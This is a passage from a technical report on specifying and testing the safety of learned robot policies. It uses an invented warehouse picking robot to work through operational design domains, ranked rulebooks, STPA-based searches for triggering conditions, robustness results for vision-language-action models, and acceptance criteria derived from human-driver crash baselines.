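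Testing also becomes unreliable. Suppose two testers review the same 1,000 recorded picks. One marks 5 as errors and the other marks 40 because she counts long pauses. Neither has been careless, but the team can't use either error rate (0.5% or 4%) as evidence until it decides whether a long pause is an error.

### A written operational design domain

The team can start by ruling out situations the robot does not need to handle. The table gives an invented operational design domain (ODD) for the fleet and a way to detect when each condition no longer holds.

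| Condition | Limit | How a departure comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Aisles 1 to 12, not the loading dock | Robot's map |
| Floor | Dry, slope under 2% | Staff report it and close the aisle |
| Light at the bin | 150 to 1,000 lux | Light sensor |
| Goods | Closed cartons on an approved list, up to 12 kg | Barcode scan and load sensor |
| People | Trained adult staff | Access control at the doors |
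| Tasks | Move cartons between bins, shelves and the robot's tray; no handing objects to people | Order software |
| Base speed | Up to 1.5 m/s | Speed monitor |

The last column matters because a limit gives little protection if nobody notices when the robot crosses it. For example, the team could require orange gloves, but a policy that confuses gloves with parcels can't be relied on to detect a worker wearing brown ones.

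This ODD excludes loose blades and handovers, which settles the knife question. Adding "no hands in bins" would not settle the glove problem. It would formally exclude the accident, but reaching in to free a jammed carton is foreseeable misuse, so the team would still have to deal with it.

The team also has to specify what the robot does when it is outside the ODD. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint from the company Wybe Labs that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a fixed sequence for exceptions. The robot secures any object it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. An ODD does not define correct behaviour for a robot inside it.

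### Site rules and floor markings

A warehouse operator controls its own aisles, so it can write a small traffic code for them. It could make aisles one-way, paint stop lines at blind corners and require robots to give way to people. A robot that meets a worker with a cart would then have to back into the nearest passing bay, and a tester could mark any other response as wrong. Staff could learn the code during training, which would give them some of the shared expectations that drivers have.

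A site's own traffic rules mostly cover how the robot's base moves and give little guidance for its arm. Temporary workers may not know the rules, and trained workers will sometimes ignore them. The rules may also differ between sites, so a policy that has learned to keep right in one building may be wrong in the next. It is therefore better to keep the rules in a map or in planning software, where the integrator can edit them, than to teach them through demonstrations.

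### Forbidden states and contact limits

Some rules can refer to physical quantities alone. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its surroundings. If s(t) is the state at time t and U is the set of unsafe states, the rule is:

s(t) ∉ U for every t

For the warehouse, U could include every state in which the base moves faster than 0.5 m/s with a heavy carton at arm's length. It could also include contact above the force limits in ISO 10218-2 and separations shorter than the minimum given by a formal safety model, which is a set of equations for safe distance and speed. Testers can check these rules from logs of speed, position and force without knowing how the policy classified an object, and a separate safety function can often enforce them.

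But geometry does not capture what objects mean. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, a motion that would be safe if the recipient were an adult. They call constraints of this kind semantic safety, and argue that it is extremely hard to define a state space that covers both the physics and the meaning of a scene.

A set of forbidden states also gives no guidance when every available action leads to one of them. If a worker's fingers are caught in the gripper, for example, holding on exceeds the force limit and letting go drops the carton, so the robot needs a way to choose the less bad outcome.

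### Ranked rulebooks

The rulebooks that Censi and colleagues developed for cars provide a way to specify correct behaviour. Each rule r assigns a number r(x) ≥ 0 to a possible outcome x, which is the whole course of events for everyone in the scene. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations. For example, Censi and colleagues recommend scoring a speed limit by how long the car exceeds it, because a yes-or-no score would rate a car that had to speed the same however long it did so.

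A rulebook adds an order of priority. If all the rules are ranked, the team compares two outcomes on the highest rule where their scores differ, and the outcome with the lower score is better. In the general definition, x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r on which x scores worse, some higher-ranked rule r′ satisfies r′(x) < r′(y). The team may leave some rules unranked, in which case some pairs of outcomes have no order and the developer is free to choose between them.

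The ranking of rules can determine which vehicle a car hits. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave a planner input indicating that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s. They limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 m to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path allowed more braking. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

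Censi and colleagues conclude that regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Robot makers can't count on such regulation soon. In *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient for AI systems that act physically. Until that changes, the warehouse operator and the people who work beside the robots should at least approve the ranking.

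A maker with several sites could keep one base rulebook and refine it for each warehouse, because some changes don't disturb the priorities already set. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule at the bottom. But a rule written after an accident usually belongs near the top, where the proof does not apply, so the team would have to check earlier conflicts again.

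A rulebook is also harder to apply to a learned policy that outputs a single motion, because there are no alternatives to compare. The nuTonomy planner generated many candidate paths and chose the one that violated the rules least. The team can still use the rulebook to score recorded runs, which gives testers the definition of an error that they lacked. It can also build the scores into training, or have the policy output several motions and select among them. Selection depends on predicting each motion's outcome correctly, so a policy that misidentifies a hand as a parcel could still rank the wrong motion first.

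### Rule sets in plain language

Large models that understand images and text make it possible to give a robot written rules that depend on what a scene or instruction means. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a list of rules, called a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt, and the model judges whether an instruction violates the list. Their examples of common-sense constraints include not pointing a knife at a person.

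"Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety" tests rule sets on its own benchmark, ASIMOV, built partly by editing hazards into photographs of homes and offices and partly from US hospital injury reports. The score is how often the model agreed with people on whether an instruction was undesirable. The best rule set, which a model generated from the edited scenes, scored 84.3%. This was better than human-written rules or no rules, but the model still disagreed with people in nearly one case in six.

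Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model look for situations that broke a rule, amend the rule and repeat. This raised one rule set's score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but after ten rounds the rules tended to be general and wordy, which makes them harder to test. Long, detailed rule sets did hold up better when the prompt told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad.

A follow-up, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), found that models had trouble with the limits of a particular robot body. It gave them written constraints, such as a payload of 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point to objects in an image that the robot could safely handle. The models violated the constraints in 38.6% to 75% of cases, although the best ones identified more than 90% of injury risks described in text. The violation rates are not accident rates,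 because every image contained at least one object that broke the constraint. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are no longer the newest.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, have since reported significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. These are Google DeepMind's own results for its own model, and its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work.

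The benchmarks also can't supply a missing convention. Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which their human raters disagreed. This is sensible when grading a model, but it would also remove the question of who should back out of an aisle if people disagree about it. Plain-language rules are useful for catching strange requests that nobody anticipated, as long as a force limit or another safety function still protects people when the model misjudges a request.

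### From a rule to a testable statement

One of the generated rules reads: "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans." Two testers could easily disagree about whether a robot had obeyed it. The team can make a rule like this testable in seven steps:

1. Describe something that an instrument can record. "Slowly" becomes the speed of the fastest point on the arm. "Predictably" needs a rule of its own.
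2. Define when the rule applies. "Near humans" becomes any part of a person within 1 m of the arm.
3. Define the violation, with a unit and a zero point, such as the number of seconds spent above 250 mm/s.
4. Choose the instruments and allow for their error. If ceiling cameras measure distance to within 10 cm, the test should apply the rule from 1.1 m.
5. Look for situations in which obeying the rule would be wrong. At 250 mm/s, for example, the arm may be too slow to move out of the way of a worker who trips.
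6. Rank the rule against those it can conflict with, and record who approved the order.
7. Have two people score the same recordings separately, and rewrite the rule if their scores differ.

The resulting requirement is "While any part of a person is within 1 m of the arm, no point on the arm moves faster than 250 mm/s." The team can test whether the robot meets this requirement, but still has to justify the 1 m and 250 mm/s values from stopping distances and contact limits.

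### Five ranked rules for the warehouse

The following invented rulebook covers the situations above, with the most important rule first.

| Rank | Rule | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither the robot nor its load strikes a person harmfully | Energy transferred above the agreed limit, in joules |
| 2 | The robot does not clamp a person above the force limit | Force above the limit multiplied by time, in newton-seconds |
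| 3 | The robot releases a load only onto a support | Energy of the fall, in joules |
| 4 | The base gives way to people in the aisle | Seconds for which it blocks someone's path |
| 5 | The robot completes the pick on time | Seconds of delay |

The fifth rule is there because a robot that never moved could satisfy the other four perfectly.

Now suppose the gripper is holding the 12 kg carton 1.2 m above the floor and pressing on a worker's fingers with 40 N more than the limit. If the robot opens the gripper, the carton falls with an energy of 12 × 9.81 × 1.2 ≈ 141 J. The robot has three options:

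| Action | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still for 60 s until a colleague helps | 0 | 2,400 N·s | 0 |
| Put the carton on a shelf, then open after 3 s | 0 | 120 N·s | 0 |
| Open within 0.2 s | 0 if the floor is clear; up to 141 J if a foot is below | 8 N·s | 141 J |

If the floor is clear, all three actions tie on Rule 1, and Rule 2 favours opening at once. If the carton would hit a foot hard enough to exceed the limit, Rule 1 eliminates opening at once, and Rule 2 favours putting the carton down first. Anyone with fingers in the gripper is probably standing close to the carton, so a robot that can't see the floor should assume that a foot is there and put the carton down. Eide and Holt's proposal to secure the load first is compatible with this, but a robot could also follow it by gripping the carton for a full minute, which is the worst option for the worker's hand.

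The ranking allows no trade-offs. One joule above the limit in Rule 1 outweighs any amount of clamping under Rule 2, so the team has to set the Rule 1 limit high enough that exceeding it is worse than any clamping. If no such limit exists, the team can give the two rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum, but it must then justify the weights.

### Whether open-ended tasks defeat any list

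Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the semantic constraints on a robot that performs open-ended tasks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier Google DeepMind model, also calls these constraints "innumerable". One reason is that hazards can depend on combinations. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a robot told to clean a kitchen must know not to mix bleach with ammonia. A robot that might handle any of 1,000 products faces 499,500 possible pairs, without counting variations in the people present or the instructions they give.

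Nobody has to deploy a robot for open-ended tasks, and tying permission to a specific task makes a finite rulebook much more plausible. If a warehouse handles only 30 classes of closed carton, there are 435 pairs of classes, and the packaging makes most of those pairs harmless. Eide and Holt's untested proposal would formalise this restriction by granting permission for one robot to do one class of task at one site. The same robot would need a new grant elsewhere, and evidence from a controlled industrial site would not count towards a grant for a private home.

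If the robot runs on a vision-language-action model and takes spoken instructions from workers, someone will eventually ask it to do something outside the approved list, such as fetch a knife. The order software should therefore enforce the restriction by accepting only tasks on the list, even if the model can do others.

Restricting a warehouse picker's tasks does not restrict the people around it. Workers will still reach into bins, and someone may leave a cup of hot coffee on a carton. Limits on force and speed provide some protection in these cases, although they would not keep the coffee from spilling. With those limits, a short list of ranked rules is a realistic specification for the picker. A household robot sold to do anything its owner asks has no comparable restriction on its tasks, so its maker could not base a safety argument on compliance with a list alone.

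## Finding the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour in a learned policy

With a ranked rulebook, testers can recognise hazardous behaviour, but they still have to find the scenes in which the policy produces it. If each robot in the invented warehouse makes 60 picks an hour, the fleet makes 4.8 million picks a year, while a test team might stage a few thousand. ISO 21448 lists several ways to choose which scenes to stage. One of them, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), suits a learned policy because it starts from the commands a machine gives and doesn't require knowing how the network works inside.

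The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed STPA, which treats a machine as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process, such as an arm moving among cartons, and sensors report what happened. Analysts then look for commands that are wrong for the situation.

### From a loss to a test

Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, a German-language paper on a driverless car, used STPA specifically to find triggering conditions. Their procedure covers the first five steps below, and a robot team needs two more:

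1. List the losses and hazards, such as an injured worker and a gripper that presses on a hand.
2. Draw the control structure. In the warehouse, order software gives the policy a task, the policy commands the arm, gripper and base, and cameras and joint sensors report back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some situation.
4. Write causal scenarios that explain why the controller would give each unsafe command.
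5. Name the triggering conditions that could set off each scenario, and the functional insufficiency that connects the two.
6. Test each candidate condition, then confirm or reject it.
7. Record what remains unknown.

Graubohm and colleagues point out that STPA does not identify the hazards used in its first step, so they must come from another source. For a robot, that source is the ISO 12100 risk assessment.

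For the third step, STPA supplies four questions to ask about every command. For the picker's command to close the gripper, they might lead to these answers:

- What if the command is missing? The arm lifts a carton that it has not gripped, and the carton falls.
- What if the command is wrong? The gripper closes while a hand is between its fingers.
- What if it comes too early or too late? The camera sees an empty gap, but a hand has moved into it by the time the fingers close.
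- What if it ends too soon or lasts too long? The fingers keep squeezing after they have met a hand.

Analysing one hazard can produce many scenarios. Graubohm and colleagues started with a car coming too close to a pedestrian and derived two hazardous behaviours: failing to brake to a halt and leaving the lane. These led to 12 unsafe control actions (not counting two by remote human operators) and 103 causal scenarios. They set aside 48 scenarios, mostly hardware or communication faults, which belong to functional safety. They explained the other 55 with 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun. Linked tables suit these results better than a tree, because some conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions.

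The list of hazardous behaviours needs particular care, because the team won't look for the causes of a behaviour it leaves out. A mobile manipulator can endanger a person nearby in more ways than a car can. It can clamp or strike them, drop something, tip over, or swing a load through the space where they are standing.

STPA also distinguishes a faulty control algorithm from a controller's incorrect model of the process. Graubohm and colleagues found the distinction unnecessary even for a conventional car computer, because both led to the same possible causes. In a learned policy, nobody can separate the two. It is more practical to sort scenarios by where the disturbance enters the control loop: the images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, the commands sent to the motors, or the physical scene.

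### Amazon Robotics' analysis of a warehouse robot

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to a warehouse robot that carries inventory between storage and picking stations while people work around it. Negri, who heads Amazon Robotics' centre for robotics safety, presented the analysis as slides at an MIT workshop in March 2026. The robot drives at up to 2.0 m/s, and a neural network combines data from its laser scanner and depth camera.

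According to the slides, this is a proposed framework in development, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the two planned trials, one with 10 robots and one with 120. The figures are therefore assumptions or targets, not field results.

Negri starts from three losses (injury, damage and downtime) and derives nine unsafe control actions:

| Command or output | How it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| Stop | Missing while a person is within braking distance |
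| Stop | Too late because perception is slow |
| Stop | Held too long after the robot mistakes an object for a person |
| Resume | Too soon, with a person still close |
| Slow down | Missing while a person is nearby |
| Slow down | Too little or too late |
| Change route | Missing when an outdated map leads into a restricted zone |
| Update of surroundings | Too late, after the robot has lost track of its position |
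| Update of surroundings | Wrong but confident, because the input is unfamiliar |

Negri argues that a traditional analysis of failed parts would hardly capture the last two. The slides also list nine selected causes, at least five of which need no broken part. In one, the robot fails to recognise staff as people because their yellow vests were absent from the training data. This is the same kind of insufficiency as the brown glove. In another, the warehouse lighting shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin (a bluer white) and accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, which more than quadruples the error rate without setting off an alarm.

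Two other causes involve time. In one, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 ms, and a person steps into the blind spot. In the other, the perception delay grows from 22 to 180 ms when 50 robots share a space designed for 20. At 2.0 m/s, the robot travels 0.13 m during the blockage and another 0.32 m during the added delay. A design with a margin of 0.4 m could cover either distance but not both, and a busy aisle makes both causes more likely. Negri does not explain why the delay grows, which would be useful to know because each robot runs its perception on its own computer.

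The example has weaknesses that a team should avoid copying. The stated operating conditions allow 40 robots per zone, which conflicts with the design figure of 20. The baseline robot is defined without a way to detect unfamiliar input or gradual drift, so the conclusion that it needed one was inevitable. The eight resulting requirements, each with a numerical threshold, lead to a run-time supervisor for the robot. The analysis doesn't cover grasping because this robot has no arm.

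### Conditions that matter when a robot handles objects

For a robot that only drives, almost any contact is a mistake, so testers can search for scenes where it comes too close to something. A picking robot has to touch something in every cycle, and the same command to close the gripper is correct on cardboard but hazardous on a person's fingers. Whether a control action is unsafe therefore depends on what is in the gripper as well as on distance.

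Handling objects creates conditions that drivers rarely face. A depth camera may measure the distance to whatever is behind the clear film around a carton, so the arm keeps pushing after it makes contact. A soft bag changes shape when the fingers touch it, so an image taken before contact no longer shows its shape. The bin walls and the arm often block the camera's view during the grasp. Some important properties, such as the weight of a closed carton, are not visible.

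A triggering condition may also arise only after the robot starts moving. Suppose the robot grips an ordinary carton slightly off centre. The carton rotates and covers the wrist camera, hiding a person's hand that was visible a second earlier. The robot's own motion created this condition, so testers would not find it by replaying recorded images and checking each output. They have to let the policy act and respond to the consequences, in simulation or on a real robot.

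### Conditions that matter when a robot moves around

Ground conditions can make a correct command hazardous. If friction alone limits braking, a base moving at speed v needs at least v² / (2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². At 1.5 m/s this is 0.19 m on a dry floor with μ = 0.6, but 0.57 m on a wet one with μ = 0.2. A camera may not distinguish the two floors, and wheel sensors can detect the difference only once the robot has started to slip.

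Loads can shift as well. If the contents of a half-full carton slide forward when the base brakes, the centre of mass moves just when the robot is least stable. Testing with evenly packed cartons of the same weight would not reveal this.

For legged robots, additional triggering conditions include stairs and soft ground that gives way under a foot. Stopping can also be hazardous. A car stays upright when it brakes to a halt, but a legged robot halfway up a staircase may need power to keep its balance, and cutting that power could drop it onto a person below. The analysis therefore has to treat "stop" as a potentially unsafe command. The wheeled picker has a milder version of this problem because braking can tip it.

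### Why a run of errors is worse than a single one

A learned policy sends commands many times a second, and most wrong ones do no harm. Suppose the hypothetical gripper closes at 100 mm/s and the policy sends 20 commands a second, so each command moves the fingers 5 mm. If one closing command is a mistake, the next can reverse it, but ten mistaken commands in a row close a 50 mm gap on whatever is inside.

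The likelihood of a run of wrong commands depends on how errors are related. If 1% of commands are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that ten particular consecutive commands are all wrong is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a glove that looks like a parcel now will still look like one 50 ms later. If each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of all ten being wrong becomes 0.01 × 0.9^9, or about 0.4%. The error rate per command is 1% in both cases, so it is a very poor measure of the hazard.

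Some policies can issue a run of wrong commands after misjudging a single image. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes models that output a chunk of future actions from one observation, which makes motion smoother but means the model replans less often. If a chunk contains ten commands, a single mistake about the glove could close the whole gap.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the control loops of seven vision-language-action models in simulation. On average, the models kept 70% of their normal success rate when 5% to 20% of commands were randomly replaced with no motion, but only 48% when every command was delayed by one to five steps. All seven lost more from delay than from dropped commands. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two disturbances may not be equally strong. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a study of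 long household tasks, warns that equal severity levels for different factors do not imply equal physical changes.

Testers should therefore log the longest run of wrong commands and how far the robot moved during it, along with the number of errors.

### Robustness experiments on vision-language-action models

A team does not have to guess all its candidate conditions, because researchers have measured which changes upset current policies. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the tasks at a time for ten models. Two of the models had these success rates:

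| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some moved the camera around the scene by tens of degrees or doubled its distance, so a knocked camera bracket would probably have less effect than the changes in the table. The result for the starting pose is more worrying for a warehouse. Every protective stop freezes the arm in its current pose, and the policy may have to resume from a pose in which no demonstration began, with the person who caused the stop still nearby.

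More varied training helped much more with some conditions than with others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses.

Some newer models lose less performance when test conditions change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, which was not trained on the alterations, completed 96.75% of the standard LIBERO runs and 80.03% of the 10,030 altered runs from Fei and colleagues' benchmark. But in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six open models averaged 58.26% under camera changes and 60.35% under changes to the robot. The model with the best score on unaltered tasks fell to 40.22% when the camera moved, so an integrator should not accept a supplier's standard benchmark score as evidence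 of robustness.

Chen and colleagues covered more of the control loop, testing 22 disturbances at three strengths over 93,800 runs. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Hiding part of the image did the most harm, followed by errors in the robot's reading of its own hand position (by 1 to 5 cm) and angle. A team that tested only changes in what the camera sees would miss the effect of these hand-reading errors.

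Instructions need their own tests, because a policy can seem to ignore its instruction in one test and fail when a clause is added to it in another. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction entirely, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, apparently because the scene was enough to identify the task. When they changed the instruction from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes the same typical failure in a newer model. Yet Chen and colleagues found that adding a single distracting clause cut OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% of its normal success rate and another model to 1.6%, while the other five kept at least 60%.

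"Wording" therefore covers several conditions, and a team should test paraphrases, extra clauses and changed targets separately. In the warehouse, a software update that adds a customer's note to each order could introduce an extra clause.

### What real robots add

Tests on real robots are slower and cover fewer conditions. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a version of π0 on one arm 2,331 times across three tasks, at about a minute per trial. They varied the object's position, the camera's position and the table's height. The object's position mattered most and the table's height least.

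In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested two grasping policies on a different robot in 12 altered conditions, with more than 500 trials. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%.

The training data probably explain the difference. Liao and colleagues trained their policy with the table 1 and 3 inches above a reference height and tested it at 2 inches. Majumdar and colleagues apparently collected their demonstrations at one height and tested at another. A list of triggering conditions should therefore give the tested heights and the range in the training data, because "changed table height" alone is too vague.

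The two studies also describe ways to find these conditions with less testing. Liao and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next test, which typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with choosing at random. Majumdar and colleagues edited photographs to show new conditions, then measured how far the policy's internal representation moved from familiar scenes. Their predictions of the success rate were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, which is accurate enough to decide what to test first. However, edited photographs cannot show a change in weight.

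### Conditions in combination

Accidents often happen only when two conditions occur together, such as a brown glove and poor light. Fei and colleagues concluded from simulation that combined changes do more harm than would be expected from their separate effects, whereas Liao and colleagues found that the combined effect is roughly the sum of the separate ones. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups compared their results with different baselines.

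Let s₀ be the success rate under normal conditions, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. The measure that Fei and colleagues used shows a harmful interaction whenever

s₁₂ < s₁ × s₂ / s₀

With invented rates of s₀ = 95%, s₁ = 75% and s₂ = 65%, the right-hand side is 51%. If the losses of 20 and 30 points add up, s₁₂ is 45%, which is below that and already counts as a harmful interaction. A team that multiplied success rates would be too optimistic in either case, so it should test the pairs of conditions it expects to occur together.

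### Task success and hazard

None of these figures is a hazard rate. Chen and colleagues recorded only whether the robot completed the task, but a robot can fail harmlessly by stopping short of a carton, or finish a pick while its elbow passes dangerously close to someone's face. When Majumdar and colleagues placed a person near the table, the success rate of the same policy barely changed, but this does not show whether the arm kept clear of the person.

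Partial credit doesn't solve this, because a more dangerous outcome can still score higher. Liao and colleagues scored the task of setting a cup upright from 0 to 3. A robot that dropped the cup onto its base earned 2.5, and one that failed completely earned 0. If the cup held hot coffee, dropping it would be more dangerous than failing completely.

A fall in success shows that a condition changes the policy's behaviour, which is enough to make it a candidate. The type of failure matters more than the number. For example, a condition that causes 350 additional failures in 1,000 picks, all of them stalls, would be less hazardous than one that causes ten in which the arm reverts to a trained task and moves at full speed to a place where nobody expects it. Testers should score every run twice, once for success and once against the rulebook, and should not drop a candidate just because success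 stayed high.

### Eight candidate conditions for the warehouse

The table applies the procedure to the invented fleet. The results are invented too.

| Candidate condition | Unsafe control action | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown glove in the bin | Gripper closes on a hand | Dummy hand with force sensors, 12 glove colours, 25 picks each | Confirmed for brown (9 of 25) and tan (2 of 25) |
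| Clear film around a carton | Arm pushes on after contact | 100 wrapped cartons, contact force logged | Not seen |
| Bent camera bracket | Arm reaches beside the carton | Bend the bracket in steps of 1° | Confirmed from 3° |
| Loose contents in a half-full carton | Base brakes hard with the arm extended | Cartons with sliding weights, robot on a tether | Confirmed above 8 kg |
| Unusual arm pose after a protective stop | Arm swings towards the person who caused the stop | 200 stops at random moments, then restart | Confirmed (6 of 200) |
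| Another robot hides a worker | Base slows too late | Dummy steps out behind a passing robot | Open: one walking speed tested |
| Customer's note in the order text | Arm reaches for the wrong carton | 300 orders with notes | Not seen |
| Wet patch in the aisle | Base starts to brake too late | Braking on a wetted floor | Confirmed: needs 0.6 m instead of 0.2 m |

The confirmed conditions need different remedies. After a protective stop, a separate program could move the arm slowly to a standard pose before the policy resumes control. A check against a marker at the start of each shift could detect a bent bracket. The wet patch lies outside the operational design domain, which requires a dry floor, but the robot may reach a spill before staff do. The base therefore needs either a lower speed or enough distance to stop on a wet floor.

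A condition may trigger hazardous behaviour even if the tests did not show it. The other ten glove colours produced no closed grasps in 25 picks each, but for any one colour this rules out only a closed-grasp probability above about 11%, at 95% confidence. The 300 orders with notes rule out a probability above about 1%. Conditions that the team has rejected should therefore stay in the table, with the number of trials for each.

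The tests measure what the policy does when a condition occurs, so their results are also not accident rates. The team has to watch the site to learn how often the condition occurs. The gripper closed on the brown glove in 36% of trials, while the earlier example assumed one such grasp in 100,000 robot-hours. Both figures can be true if a brown glove enters a bin during a pick once in 36,000 robot-hours.

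### When to stop searching

Graubohm and colleagues leave open how to check that an STPA was thorough, but a team can at least check it for obvious gaps. The picker has four main commands (close the gripper, open it, move the arm and drive the base). Asking four questions about each command, for each of the five places where a disturbance can enter, gives 80 combinations. Each combination should have a candidate condition or a written reason for having none.

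A second team, working independently, makes it possible to estimate roughly how many conditions the first one missed. If one team finds 24 conditions, another finds 20 and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. The teams have found 28 between them, so about two are missing. However, the formula assumes that all conditions are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Both teams may overlook the same conditions, such as gloves, so the estimate is probably too low.

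Test records can also be used to estimate the share of future hazardous events that will come from conditions nobody has seen yet. Suppose testers have seen 200 hazardous events, and 12 of them came from conditions that occurred only once. By Good–Turing estimation, about 12 / 200 = 6% of future hazardous events would come from unseen conditions. This holds only if the tests resemble normal operation. Tests chosen to provoke errors, or chosen by a statistical model as in Liao and colleagues' method, would distort the estimate. Their model could also vary only three factors, while everything else, including the lighting, stayed the same.

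How long the team searches for triggering conditions should depend on what protects people from the ones it misses. If the gripper has a force cap, a glove colour that the search missed will cause a failed pick and perhaps frighten someone, so the team can stop fairly early. Without a force cap, none of these estimates could justify stopping after a few thousand trials.

The record of unknowns should be specific enough to act on. "Other clothing may cause errors" is of little use to a warehouse manager. An entry such as "No tests with wet gloves, bare hands with tattoos, or light below 150 lux; the supplier has not disclosed the training images" identifies which conditions to test next and which to report if they occur in the aisle.

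## Setting acceptance criteria without a human driver as baseline

In 6 of 200 invented restarts, the warehouse robot's arm swung towards the person who had just stopped it. Whether six is too many depends on how often people stop the robot, how often a swing injures someone and what injury rate the team has set as its acceptance criterion. Developers of automated cars can derive that criterion from the injury rate of human drivers, but robot makers need another basis.

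### Where driving gets its baseline

For cars, traffic statistics supply a rate. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, retrace an example from ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. If drivers in a country cover M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

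B = M / A

The example requires unintended braking to be no more frequent than that, and the developer can add a safety factor.

Lawmakers have chosen a stricter reference than the average driver. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Bennett Jones' law firm summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Canada, for example, must still write the framework into domestic law before it can be enforced there.

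Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words, "careful and competent", and requires a statement of safety principles to apply them. A consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

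Developers can also compare their cars with human drivers directly. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 in its human benchmark. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo built the benchmark from police records, weighted it by where its cars drive, and corrected the injury figure for unreported crashes. The human injury crash rate varied from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so there is no single human baseline even for driving.

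IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by a US insurers' research institute, found a smaller advantage for Waymo, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. Both comparisons use average drivers, including tired and drunk ones. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human fleet includes old cars, so the result may mostly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. A lower crash rate than the average driver's therefore does not prove that a car matches a careful and competent driver.

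### What robots lack

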